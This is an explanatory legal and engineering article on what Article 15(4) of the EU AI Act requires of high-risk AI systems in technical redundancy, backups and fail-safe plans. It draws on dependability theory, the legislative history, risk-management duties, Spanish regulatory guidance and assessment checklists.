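# Technical redundancy, backup and fail-safe requirements for high-risk AI under the EU AI Act

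## What the rule says and the engineering terms behind it

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, places its strictest product requirements on the systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15(4) requires these systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" that arise inside the system or in its surroundings, particularly where the system interacts with people or other systems. The same paragraph, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, names "technical redundancy solutions", including "backup or fail-safe plans", as one possible way to make a system robust.

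The Act does not define these engineering terms, though its preamble briefly explains fail-safe plans. The terms come from dependability engineering, an older discipline that deals with keeping computers and machines trustworthy when parts of them go wrong.

### Which systems, whose duty, and from when

The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Most such systems today contain a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules, but the Act also covers systems that involve no training.

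An AI system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III of the Act lists the uses. Legal 500's law-firm note *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says these include recruitment and the management of workers, creditworthiness, life and health insurance, education, biometrics, critical infrastructure, law enforcement, migration and the courts. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview includes software that sorts CVs and software that scores exams among its examples.

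Annex I lists EU product-safety laws, including those for medical devices, toys and lifts. The European Commission's *Article 6* page sets out two conditions for AI in these products to count as high-risk. The AI must be a safety component of the product, or the product itself, and the product must require assessment by an outside body before it goes on sale. The Commission gives an AI application in robot-assisted surgery as an example of a safety component. In 2026 the legislators narrowed that term to components whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or whose malfunction would endanger people or property. A feature that serves only convenience or performance does not count unless its failure would put someone's health or safety at risk.

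The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, introduced the narrowing and also removed machinery from the direct scope of the high-risk requirements. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the separate EU regulation on machinery, to apply by 2 August 2028. The duty of resilience will therefore apply to the AI controller of a factory robot indirectly, through that regulation. Civil aviation is treated separately, with the Commission taking the high-risk requirements into account when it makes aviation rules.

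The Act divides its duties mainly between providers and deployers. According to the definitions quoted in guidance from the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, for money or free of charge. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority in a professional activity. For example, a company that sells CV-sorting software is a provider, and an employer who uses it is a deployer. Article 15 governs how systems are designed and developed, so its duties fall mostly on the provider. This is a practical difficulty because some kinds of backup, such as a clerk who can take over the work, exist only in the deployer's organisation.

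None of these duties applies yet. Under the Digital Omnibus, they start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I. The Parliament and the Council signed that regulation on 8 July 2026, and EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, lists it as in force. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, which the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, gives the same two dates. In the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, the legislators say they delayed the duties because technical standards were late and national authorities were slow to be set up. The Legal 500 note points out that the new dates do not depend on the standards being ready.

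A high-risk system placed on the market before the date the Act's high-risk rules start applying to it comes under them only if its design later changes significantly. This is judged by type and model, so a manufacturer may keep selling new units of an unchanged design. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. A CV-sorting program that a private employer bought in 2026 may therefore never have to meet Article 15(4) if its maker doesn't redesign it.

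### Fault, error and failure

Dependability engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, which are near synonyms in ordinary speech. Article 15(4) uses "errors" and "faults" side by side. The usual reference for the distinction is *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). It defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the established or supposed cause of an error.

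In a bank's credit-scoring system, for example, a programmer might forget that some applicants are paid in another currency and write code that treats every salary as an amount in euros. This omission is the fault. It can stay in the program for years without any effect, and during that time engineers call it dormant. Then someone applies who earns 8,000 Polish zloty a month, a little under 2,000 euros, and the system records an income of 8,000 euros. The recorded figure is the error, which is still confined to the system. The failure occurs when the system sends the bank a score that is much too favourable because it is based on this figure.

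Laprie's *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems* names each link in the chain. Activation turns a fault into an error, propagation turns an error into a failure, and causation carries the failure into the next system, where it counts as a fault. In the bank lending department's process, the wrong score is a fault, and the failure is a loan that the customer cannot repay.

An error does not always lead to a failure. The system may never use the wrong figure, or may overwrite it in time. A routine may also compare the stated income with the payments into the applicant's account and withhold the score when the two disagree. Avižienis and colleagues use the term protective redundancy for additions like this routine, which are meant to prevent an error from leading to a failure. Redundancy in general means having more than one way to perform a function, so that one failure does not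 necessarily stop it. Here, the bank has two ways to establish the applicant's income.

The currency bug is still in the program. Redundancy is a form of what engineers call fault tolerance, which means avoiding failures while faults are present. Avižienis and colleagues list three other approaches: preventing faults, removing them, and forecasting how many remain and what they might do. A provider can make a system more resilient by any of the four, but the sentence on redundancy in Article 15(4) covers only fault tolerance.

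### Stopping and carrying on

The Act's phrase "backup or fail-safe plans" covers two measures with different aims. A backup keeps the service running by taking over when the main channel (one complete path from input to output) fails. A fail-safe system responds to the failure of a part by entering a safe state, a condition that it can hold and in which the risk of harm is acceptable. Often this means stopping the service. *Recital 75*, in the Act's preamble and available at artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes fail-safe plans as "mechanisms enabling the system to safely interrupt its operation" when certain anomalies occur or when it operates outside boundaries set in advance. The recital does not mention backups.

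A railway signal is a simple example of interruption. On many lines, a weak current runs through the rails of each stretch of track and holds a relay closed, and the signal can show green only while the relay stays closed. When a train enters the stretch, its wheels and axles short-circuit the current, the relay opens and the signal turns red. A broken wire or a dead battery also turns the signal red, because the designers arranged the circuit so that its most common faults have the same effect as a train on the track. Red is the safe state because stopping trains delays them but does not raise the risk of a collision.

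An airliner in flight cannot reach a safe state until it is on the ground. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers translate the pilot's movements of the controls into movements of the surfaces that steer the plane, and if all the computers stopped, the pilot could lose control. Designers therefore make flight control fail-operational, which means that it keeps performing its function after a failure. Several computers share the work, and if one fails, the others carry on. If too many fail, the system changes to a fallback mode, a reduced or alternative way of operating for when the normal one cannot be trusted. The computers might then pass on the pilot's commands more directly and give up some of their automatic protection against a stall, so the plane still flies, but less well.

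Avižienis and colleagues define terms that help explain the recital. A fail-halt system is one whose failures are, to an acceptable extent, all halts. A fail-safe system is one whose failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor, meaning that the harm is about as large as the benefit that correct service would have brought. A catastrophic failure does harm that is orders of magnitude greater than that benefit. A halt is a minor failure for the railway signal, so a fail-halt signal is also fail-safe. In flight control a halt is catastrophic, so a flight computer that reliably switched itself off at the first anomaly, with nothing to take its place, would be fail-halt but not fail-safe.

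The recital's description stresses interruption, so it is closer to fail-halt, and only the word "safely" requires more than stopping. An off switch is easy to provide, but the provider must also determine what situation results once the system has stopped, which is not obvious for many high-risk systems. For example, a surgical instrument that freezes mid-cut may do more harm than one that finishes the movement, and a benefits system that stops issuing decisions leaves people without money.

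Designers often combine the two approaches, using a backup for early failures and a safe state if the backup also fails. They still have to decide, for each function, how much doubt should trigger a stop. With a very cautious threshold, the system loses much of the continuity that the backup was meant to provide.

### Failures that strike one copy and failures that strike them all

A spare part is worth having if it still works when the original does not. Whether it does depends on the kind of failure.

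A random failure comes from wear or chance, such as when a component deteriorates, radiation flips a bit in a memory chip, or a power surge upsets a processor. A second, identical computer is a good safeguard against such failures because the two are unlikely to break at the same moment. The main remaining risk is what engineers call a common-cause failure, in which a single cause disables both computers, such as the loss of a shared power supply.

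A systematic failure originates in the design and recurs in every copy under the same conditions. If the bank with the currency bug ran its scoring program on ten servers, the applicant with the Polish salary would get the same wrong score from all ten. Hardware has such failures too. Avižienis and colleagues note that chip makers keep finding design faults in their microprocessors after production has started, and publish lists of these errata for as long as the chip is in use. In the same taxonomy, an activation pattern is the input that triggers a dormant fault. Identical copies have the same activation patterns, so if they all receive the same input, it triggers the fault in all of them together.

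A trained model's errors are systematic in this sense. Training fixes the model's numerical parameters, and every copy uses the same ones. Suppose the bank replaces its scoring rules with a learned component whose training data included hardly any self-employed people with irregular incomes. The model may well misjudge them, and a standby copy would then misjudge the same people in the same way. Some models, including chatbots, choose their outputs partly at random, so two runs on the same input can disagree, but both draw from the same skewed probabilities.

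The computers that run a model still break at random, and a spare server with a copy of the model remains as good a remedy as ever. A crashed server is also easy to notice. In their 2004 taxonomy, Avižienis and colleagues distinguish failures that a system signals to its users from those it does not. A model's mistakes are usually unsignalled. A wrong credit score looks just like a right one, so neither a person nor a program has an evident reason to switch to the backup. In some uses, people will not even agree that a failure occurred, and Avižienis and colleagues acknowledge that failures can be "subjective and disputable". For example, a salary in the wrong currency is plainly an error, but two experienced recruiters can disagree about whether a program ranked ten candidates correctly.

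Engineers have an established way to address systematic failure called diverse redundancy, in which they build the channels differently so that they are less likely to fail together. For hand-written software, this means using different teams or methods. For learned components, it would presumably mean using different data or kinds of model, but only measurement can show whether such models err on different inputs.

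Article 15(4) offers redundancy as a way to achieve robustness without distinguishing random failures from systematic ones. Engineers developed hardware redundancy chiefly against random failures, whereas the errors of a trained model are systematic. A provider who installs a second server with the same model on it has redundancy in the ordinary sense, but this does nothing for the applicants whom the model misjudges. The practical value of the clause depends on how much of the hardware method still works for learned components.

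## How binding the redundancy clause is

Article 15(4) requires a provider to deliver a resilient system and names redundancy as one way to achieve this, but it does not require a backup. Whether a provider can safely leave out redundancy depends on how much resilience the Act requires and what other measures could provide it.

### What each verb requires

In EU legislation, "shall" marks a duty and "may" marks something permitted or possible. Article 15(4) opens with two duties. High-risk systems "shall be as resilient as possible" regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies, and "technical and organisational measures shall be taken in this regard". The first duty concerns the result and the second the effort, so a provider that took no measures would be in breach even if its system never failed.

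The redundancy clause switches to "may". In the official text on the European Commission's page, robustness "may be achieved through technical redundancy solutions", which "may include backup or fail-safe plans". A provider can therefore make its system robust by other means, such as better training data, more thorough testing or a narrower intended purpose. A provider that chooses redundancy still does not have to use a backup or fail-safe plan.

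Of the four sentences in Article 15(4), only the one on redundancy does not use "shall". The next sentence requires providers of systems that keep learning in use to deal with the risk that biased outputs shape later inputs, as could happen if a recruitment tool retrained itself on its own shortlists.

The words "may be achieved" do not guarantee that redundancy will be enough. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) explain in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that a provider gains a legal presumption of conformity by following harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the Commission has approved for the purpose. A standby model brings no such presumption, so an authority could still find a system with two models too fragile.

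The redundancy sentence in Article 15 uses "may", although a common paraphrase has the Act calling for redundancy "where appropriate". That phrase comes from paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, under which technical solutions for AI-specific vulnerabilities "shall include, where appropriate," measures against attacks such as the poisoning of training data. The paraphrase makes the redundancy clause stricter than it is, because "shall include, where appropriate" obliges a provider to take a measure once it is appropriate, while "may" leaves it optional in all circumstances. The phrase does not come from a newer version of the law either. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a redline of every change the legislators made in July 2026, shows no changes to the wording of Article 15.

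Nolte and colleagues misquote the end of the redundancy clause as "back-up or contingency plans", where the official English text has "fail-safe" instead of "contingency". The difference matters because a contingency plan can be a printed list of phone numbers, whereas the fail-safe plan in recital 75 is a mechanism that interrupts the system.

### How the wording came about

The clause was Article 15(3) in the Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, settled its position in December 2022, and Parliament adopted its amendments in June 2023, according to Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023), a comparison of the negotiating texts. EUR-Lex prints Parliament's amendments beside the Commission's wording, so readers can trace each phrase.

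| Subject | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, 2023 | Act as adopted, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience | "shall be resilient" | "shall be as resilient as possible" | "shall be as resilient as possible" |
| Measures | No mention | Technical and organisational measures "shall be taken" to this end | The same duty, in a sentence of its own |
| Redundancy | "may be achieved through technical redundancy solutions" | The same, by the provider "with input from the user, where necessary" | The Commission's wording |
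| Stopping the system | A "stop" button or a similar procedure | The procedure must allow a halt "in a safe state", with an exception | A halt "in a safe state", without the exception |

The words "as resilient as possible" were therefore already in Parliament's amendment before the final negotiations. Parliament also tried to change the redundancy sentence to say that the "appropriate provider" could achieve robustness through redundancy, with input from the user (the drafts' term for the deployer) where necessary. "Where necessary" applied to the user's input, not to redundancy itself. The final Act dropped the insertion, so the redundancy sentence still has its 2021 wording.

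The wording "as resilient as possible" softened the rule if "resilient" alone meant withstanding every fault, since no provider could have complied with that. If "resilient" meant only reasonably sturdy, the wording made the rule stricter. Nolte and colleagues conclude that the robustness duty is stricter than the duty to resist attacks, because the final text requires a system to be "as resilient as possible" against accidental errors but only "resilient" against attacks. One reason they suggest is that a provider can largely control accidental causes but not attackers.

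The comparison is sound, since a court will probably assume that neighbouring paragraphs differ for a reason. The suggested reason is weaker, because Article 15(4) expressly covers errors that arise in the system's surroundings and from its interaction with people, and a provider has little control over what an operator does. Nolte and colleagues describe the difference between the two standards as slight at most.

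Parliament also wanted Article 15(1) to require "state-of-the-art measures, according to the specific market segment". Under that wording, an authority could have argued that redundancy was compulsory in any industry where it is usual. The final Article 15 omits it. Article 8 still mentions the state of the art, but as one factor to take into account in meeting the requirements.

### Example or default

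The final text leaves open whether a provider that installs no redundancy must be able to justify the omission. If redundancy is merely an example, a provider that makes its system resilient by other means need not explain why it left redundancy out. But the text can also be read as allowing providers to omit redundancy only if they can justify doing so.

The case for treating the redundancy clause as a mere example starts with its wording. The legislators used "may" twice in one sentence, but a few lines later they wrote "shall include, where appropriate", so they evidently knew how to draft a conditional duty and did not do so here. Recital 75 supports this reading. In the copy published by DATUREX, a data-protection firm in Dresden, the technical solutions for robustness "may include for instance" fail-safe mechanisms. Recitals are not strictly binding, though Nolte and colleagues note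 that the EU's Court of Justice gives them great weight.

The Act does require redundancy elsewhere. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that picks a face out of a crowd, until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. There is an exception for policing, migration, border control and asylum where the double check is disproportionate under the law. Legislators could have required a second channel in every high-risk system just as explicitly.

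The argument that providers must justify leaving out redundancy starts from the words "as resilient as possible" in the opening sentence of Article 15(4). Suppose that a bank's credit-scoring service runs on one server, and that a second would keep it running if the first failed. Since adding a second server is clearly possible, the service is less resilient than it could be, and the provider needs a reason why it still meets the standard. The word "may" in the redundancy clause does not supply that reason, because it lets the provider choose the means but does not change the required result.

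Article 9 on risk management adds to this argument by requiring providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", and then to take "adequate mitigation and control measures", where appropriate, against the risks they cannot eliminate. A backup is one such measure. So although the redundancy sentence lacks the words "where appropriate", Article 9 can still require redundancy when the provider has found a risk that it cannot eliminate through design and a backup is an appropriate way to control it.

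Nolte and colleagues read the "appropriate level" of robustness in Article 15(1) as meaning "as resilient as possible". This supports the argument that a provider must justify omitting redundancy, though they do not discuss such omissions. No court has decided the question, because the duties do not apply yet.

The two views conflict less than they seem to. The sentence on redundancy does not create a duty to explain anything, but Articles 9 and 11 oblige the provider to show that its measures as a whole are adequate. A provider that leaves out an obvious remedy for a known fault will therefore have to address the omission. How much it has to write depends on how well the remedy works. It would need a good reason for leaving out the second server, because standby servers are cheap and their benefit is well known. A page of test results might be enough to justify leaving out a second model,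 if they show that the candidate model gets the same applicants wrong as the first.

Some scholars consider redundancy indispensable for certain uses, whatever verb the clause contains. Ludvigsen, Nagaraja and Daly (2022), in *The Dangers of Computational Law and Cybersecurity*, examine software that automates legal decisions and point out that an attacker could halt a largely automated court system unless it had backups that let it return to working without the software. They argue that resilience in this field requires other systems or people that can take over in an emergency, as well as ways to recover afterwards. They found the Commission's draft of Article 15 clear and close to good engineering practice, and worried more about enforcement. They do not claim that the clause requires redundancy, but a provider of court software would find it hard to call its product as resilient as possible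 if the court could not work without it.

### How much resilience is enough

Other articles limit the phrase "as resilient as possible", which read literally has no upper limit, since an engineer can always add another computer. Under Article 8, providers meet the requirements in light of the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, which is roughly what competent specialists currently know how to do. A remedy that exists only as a laboratory result is therefore hardly compulsory. The standard changes with the state of the art. Nolte and colleagues conclude that a provider must regularly redetermine the right level of robustness, because risk management under Article 9 is a continuous process.

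Article 9 limits the duty further. It covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. It also calls for an appropriate balance between the various requirements. A measure that serves one requirement may harm another. For example, a monitor that withholds doubtful credit scores might withhold far more for self-employed applicants than for employees. Article 9 also allows some risk to remain if it "is judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and the harms include damage to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety.

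Legal scholars have compared this scheme with ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), a principle of safety regulation. ALARP prohibits the greatest risks and requires no action on the smallest. For risks in between, the operator must keep adding safety measures until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. A measure can therefore be compulsory even if it costs somewhat more than its expected benefit.

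Suppose, with invented figures, that a monitoring system on an electricity grid has a 1 in 200 chance each year of missing an overload that leads to a blackout, and that the blackout would do €40 million of damage. The expected loss is €200,000 a year. An independent limiter that caught nine out of ten such misses would cut that loss by €180,000. If the limiter costs €50,000 a year, ALARP requires it. At €250,000 a year it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but ALARP might still require it, since the cost exceeds the benefit but not grossly. At €5 million a year the operator could leave it out.

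The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the limiter catches nine out of ten misses. If the limiter reads the same faulty sensor as the monitor, it may catch none, and then even a cheap one would be a waste of money.

Unlike ALARP, which makes cost part of the test, Article 9 requires risk reduction "in as far as technically feasible" and does not mention cost. Those who want cost considered can cite the words "reasonably" and "appropriate balance", and the general principle of EU law that burdens must be proportionate to their aim. A defence based on cost alone would still be risky. Article 17 lets small firms run simpler quality management in proportion to their size, but requires them to respect the same level of protection the Act sets for everyone.

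### A grid monitor and a CV ranker

Annex III covers AI that serves as a safety component in supplying electricity. Since the narrowing of 2026, software that only reduces the grid's running costs would usually fall outside this category. An example of a safety component would be a learned system that monitors the temperature and load of power lines and disconnects a line before it overheats. A missed overload can black out a region within minutes, including its hospitals and traffic lights, and nobody may have time to step in. Grid engineers have long used simple protective relays that cut a line when the current passes a fixed limit. These relays work without AI and are part of the state of the art.

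A provider that left the learned component as the only protection would find that choice very hard to defend, because the intended purpose is safety, the harm is severe, and the alternative is familiar and affordable. The permissive "may" therefore makes almost no practical difference in this case, except that it lets the provider choose the kind of redundancy, whether a relay, a second system with its own sensors, or a limit on what the learned component may do.

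A tool that ranks CVs needs less protection against breakdowns. If it is out of service for a day, recruiters can read the applications themselves or wait until tomorrow, so a provider could reasonably decide that a standby server is not worth having. A standby server also would not prevent the more serious hazard, which is that the tool ranks suitable people too low while running normally, perhaps everyone with a gap in their employment.

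ALARP is also harder to apply here because there is no accepted price for a lost chance at a job, let alone for discrimination. Each harm is smaller than a blackout, but the tool may repeat it thousands of times, and rejected applicants may never find out. The provider might test the tool on different groups of applicants, require recruiters to review a sample of low-ranked CVs, and have the tool withhold its score when a CV is unlike those it was trained on. Only the last two measures resemble redundancy or a fail-safe plan. If such measures reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, the provider does not need a second model, but it still has to show that the measures work.

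For products under Annex I, sectoral law may change how binding the redundancy clause is. Osborne Clarke's redline contains a new provision that lets the Commission limit requirements in Articles 9 to 15 where other laws, such as those on medical devices, already give equivalent or better protection. The Commission must specify which systems and requirements are affected by 2 August 2027. A maker of surgical AI might then find part of its resilience duty in medical-device law, although the overall level of protection must not fall.

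### The duty to make stopping possible

Article 14, on human oversight, contains a stronger counterpart to the fail-safe half of the redundancy clause. Under Article 14(4)(e), the provider must supply the system so that the people overseeing it can intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button, or something equivalent, that brings it to rest "in a safe state". This duty is mandatory ("shall"), but it applies only "as appropriate and proportionate".

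The fail-safe plans in recital 75 have the system interrupt itself, while Article 14 leaves that decision to a person. A provider could therefore satisfy Article 14 with a stop button and no automatic stop, though the button would be of little use against a fault that does its damage in half a second. An automatic stop that nobody can trigger by hand would not satisfy Article 14.

The Commission's draft required only a "stop" button or similar procedure. Parliament added that the system must halt in a safe state, except where human interference would increase the risks or impair the system's performance. The exception for impaired performance would have been very wide, since almost any interruption reduces performance. The final Act kept the safe state requirement and dropped both exceptions. A provider whose system is dangerous to interrupt must therefore rely on the general words "appropriate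 and proportionate", or on the option of letting a person intervene without stopping the system.

The Act does not define a safe state, and some systems cannot reach one in the engineering sense without a backup. When an operator switches off the grid monitor, for example, the power lines keep carrying current without its protection. The halt is safe only if something else, such as the relays, is protecting the lines by then. A provider that has no duty to install a backup under Article 15(4) may therefore need one to comply with Article 14(4)(e).

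Halting the CV ranker can leave applications unranked and waiting for a recruiter. But if the recruiter's software treats unranked applications as rejected, the halt would reject everyone still in the queue. The provider has to know how the surrounding software handles a missing rank before it can call the halted state safe.

### Who has to do what

Article 15(4) does not specify who must take the "technical and organisational measures", but Article 16 makes the provider responsible for compliance with all the requirements in that part of the Act. This responsibility includes organisational measures that only the deployer can carry out, such as keeping a clerk ready to take over.

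Article 14 offers a partial solution. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or, before the sale, identify measures for the deployer to implement. If the provider plans for staff to take over during an outage, it must disclose that plan, and the instructions for use must describe the oversight measures. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk.

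A manual backup can lapse because Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures. For example, the provider of a benefits system may specify that caseworkers can process claims by hand, and the agency may agree but cut half of its caseworkers two years later. The backup would still exist on paper, but the agency might not have enough staff to use it. Parliament's unsuccessful amendment would at least have included the deployer's contribution in the redundancy sentence, although "input from the user" is much weaker than a duty to keep enough staff.

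The clause is also limited to "technical redundancy solutions", so a clerk who takes over from the system fits more naturally among the organisational measures mentioned in the Act's previous sentence. Nolte and colleagues observe that the Act uses "robustness" and "technical robustness" inconsistently, and that robustness may include organisational measures too. A human backup can help a provider meet the duty of resilience whether it is classed as technical or organisational.

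### What the provider must write down

Article 11 requires the provider to draw up technical documentation before the system goes on sale and to keep it up to date. The documentation must show that the system complies, and Annex IV lists its minimum contents. These include the system's architecture, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and any trade-offs among the technical solutions for meeting the requirements. Annex IV has no separate entry for backups or fail-safe plans, so the provider's reasons for using or omitting redundancy belong with this material, together with the risk management file that Article 9 requires. Small and medium-sized firms may use a simplified form, as may somewhat larger companies, known as small mid-caps, since 2026.

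Nolte and colleagues argue that the provider should assess each component individually and then derive the performance of the whole system from the results. This is not enough for redundancy unless the provider also measures how the components fail together, because individual test results are the same whether or not the components' errors overlap. Suppose two models are each wrong in 1 case out of 100. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1 case out of 10,000. If they err on the same cases, both are wrong in 1 case out of 100, so the second model provides no backup.

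Deployers receive instructions for use, which under Article 13 must state the level of accuracy and robustness that the provider has tested and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. A fallback mode is such a circumstance if its results are worse than normal. Article 15(1) also requires systems to perform "consistently" throughout their lifecycle, but Nolte and colleagues point out that the Act does not explain how to measure this. They mention variation over time in a metric such as accuracy as one possible measure. By that measure, a system that spends weeks in a weaker fallback mode would look inconsistent, even if the fallback had prevented a worse outcome. A provider can reduce this problem by testing the fallback separately and stating its accuracy in the instructions.

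The instructions must also list the computing resources and maintenance the system needs, which would include a standby server if the deployer has to run it. They must also describe any changes the provider has planned in advance, and switching to a backup model outside those plans might count as modifying the system. Article 12 requires the system to record events that help identify risks. It does not list the use of a fallback among these events, but if the log omits it, an investigator would learn little from the log about why the system made a particular decision.

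Finally, Article 17 requires the provider to have a documented quality management system that covers the handling of modifications and the management of resources, including security of supply. Security of supply is a practical concern when the provider's main model and backup both come from one outside supplier, since one cancelled contract could remove both. The provider must keep the technical documentation available to the authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market.

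### Fines

Authorities can fine a provider for selling a system that is not resilient enough, or for failing in its other duties under Article 16, but not merely for having no backup. Article 99 of the Act caps these fines at €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the cap is the lower of the two. A group with a turnover of €2 billion could face a fine of up to €60 million, and a small firm with a turnover of €10 million could face one of up to €300,000. The same caps apply to deployers that breach Article 26, for example by ignoring the instructions for human oversight.

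A provider that gives the authorities incorrect or misleading information risks a separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. This could apply to a provider that describes a second copy of its model as an independent check when it knows that both copies make the same mistakes. When setting any fine, authorities consider the gravity and duration of the breach, whether it was intentional or negligent, and the technical and organisational measures the company had taken. A backup may therefore reduce the fine even if it failed to prevent the harm.

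## What guidance and draft standards ask providers to do

The Act does not explain how to design a backup, so a provider who wants one has to turn to official guidance, published checklists and technical standards. The guidance and checklists mostly concern keeping a system running, and offer much less help with a model that runs normally but gives wrong answers. A European standard on robustness might fill the gap, but work on its present form began only in August 2026.

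### The Spanish guide

The robustness guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), has a section on redundancy and backup plans. The guide came out of a Spanish pilot for a regulatory sandbox, in which companies work through the Act's requirements with the authorities. It is not legally binding, and AESIA presents it as practical advice until harmonised standards exist. AESIA revised the guide on 10 December 2025, before the Digital Omnibus became law.

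AESIA gives the provider the main responsibility for redundancy. The provider should automatically copy data, models, algorithms and logs, and supply tools for restoring them after a failure. It should keep copies both locally and elsewhere, ideally on a second device or in secure cloud hosting. It should also record where the data came from and how it has changed, so that staff can trace a drop in performance to an altered dataset. AESIA suggests counting incorrect data restores as one measure of how well these arrangements work.

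The section also calls for mechanisms that let these components fail safely, but AESIA recommends the same infrastructure for safe failure as for copying and recovery: data centres in different places, capacity that grows with demand, availability monitoring, and backup systems that track data versions. These are sound ways to recover from a crash, but a second data centre keeps the service running instead of bringing it to a safe state.

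Deployers must know what redundancy the provider has planned. If they install the system on their own premises, they must also follow the provider's installation and maintenance instructions exactly. A provider who relies on a second site must therefore include it in those instructions.

The English version of the guide quotes Article 15(4) as "backups or fail-safe plans", but the official text is "backup or fail-safe plans". A backup plan can be any arrangement for carrying on, whereas backups are usually copies. The section mostly follows the narrower meaning.

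### Availability and correctness

AESIA's example is a system that assesses whether crime reports made to the police are false. People can file a report at any police station at any time, so the provider spreads storage and application servers over data centres in different places. If one site fails, the others keep running. Before distributing an update across the whole infrastructure, a tool runs a series of tests and checks the system's accuracy.

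Running the system at several sites protects its availability, meaning whether it responds when someone uses it. It does not make the responses more likely to be correct, because every site runs the same model.

Suppose, with invented figures, that each data centre is down 1% of the time and that the model wrongly flags 2% of genuine reports as false. With one data centre, the system is unavailable for about 88 hours a year. With two that fail independently, both are down at the same time for less than an hour a year. If people file 100,000 genuine reports a year, evenly spread, a system with one data centre assesses 99,000 of them and wrongly flags 1,980. With two, it assesses almost all of them and wrongly flags about 2,000. The second data centre therefore adds about 20 mistakes, on reports that an officer would otherwise have read without the system.

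AESIA says that classifying a true report as false is especially serious, because the police would then not handle the report properly. The redundancy in its example does not address that error.

The guide deals with wrong answers elsewhere. The provider of the police system builds a second, much simpler function based on how often certain words occur in true and false reports, and compares its results with the model's predictions, but only during verification and validation. In live operation, the same function could pass disagreements to an officer. It would then act as a checker, though not a very independent one, because it uses the same words as the model.

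AESIA comes closer to redundancy for correctness in its other example, a system that ranks employees for promotion. Data from some employees' records may fail to reach the system, which would put those employees at a disadvantage. The system therefore alerts staff when it has less information than average about an employee. It can also produce an alternative ranking that fills the gaps with estimates based on employees whose records are complete. The deployer can then compare this with the original ranking, which treats missing data as if there were nothing to record. The estimates could still be wrong if people with incomplete records differ from other employees, for example because most of them joined through a takeover.

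### Shutdown when nobody responds

AESIA also recommends that a system alert the people responsible when its robustness is compromised, and shut itself down if none of them responds within a predefined safe period. This approach combines the human intervention in Article 14 with the automatic interruption in recital 75.

The provider has to choose the waiting period, and the right length varies widely between systems. A promotion system that sends an alert on Friday evening could probably wait until Monday, while a grid monitor might have to act within seconds. That leaves people so little time to respond to the alert that the provider is in effect designing an automatic stop.

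The shutdown also depends on detecting that robustness is compromised. AESIA asks the provider to document minimum acceptable values for its robustness metrics. If the provider cannot guarantee these values, it must offer a way to notify a human operator, to interrupt the system, or both. In live use, however, there may be no correct answers to compare the system's outputs with, because the police may need months to establish whether a report was true. For such cases, AESIA recommends estimating a classification model's performance from its confidence scores. This method will miss errors the model makes with high confidence.

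### Two checklists

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) translates the Act's requirements into checks that an assessor could carry out. The checks are either controls, which cover processes, documents and safeguards, or tests, which measure how a system behaves. Under "fail-over architecture", the assessor checks that the system has redundant components to keep it working after a failure, and under "human fallback", that it can hand control to a person when it fails.

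Both of these are controls that an assessor could approve after reading a design document, even if the standby had never taken over and the person named in the document had left the company. The list also includes chaos engineering, a test in which engineers deliberately cause faults, such as a server crash, under conditions close to real operation. That would show whether the fail-over works, but not whether the standby model gives better answers than the one it replaces. The robustness table has no comparable test for human fallback.

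*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026), written with co-authors at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, provides a checklist of 488 guiding questions for recruitment tools that use another company's large language model, the kind of model behind most chatbots. The item on redundancy is marked "Not Legally Binding", in keeping with the "may" in Article 15(4). But an assessment aims to satisfy every item, so a company that follows the checklist closely would treat redundancy as something it ought to have.

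One question is whether the provider has documented redundancy for each component of the pipeline, and why its choices guarantee an appropriate level of robustness. The pipeline extracts information from CVs and job descriptions, converts it to numbers, scores the candidates and draws up a shortlist for a recruiter, who makes the decision. Checking each component is useful because a single language model may perform several of these stages. If the company that runs the model has an outage, all of those stages stop, and if the model misreads a CV, the mistake affects the score.

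The other redundancy questions cover where the provider keeps copies and who maintains them, how often it makes backups and checks that it can restore them, and whether the standby resources can handle peak load. A provider that depends on an outside model must also describe the contractual safeguards that would keep its system robust. These questions mainly concern availability. Punzi and colleagues address correctness more directly in their questions on human oversight, which cover whether the system withholds its output when confidence is low or a CV does not fit the target population, and whether it suspends itself when uncertainty exceeds a set threshold.

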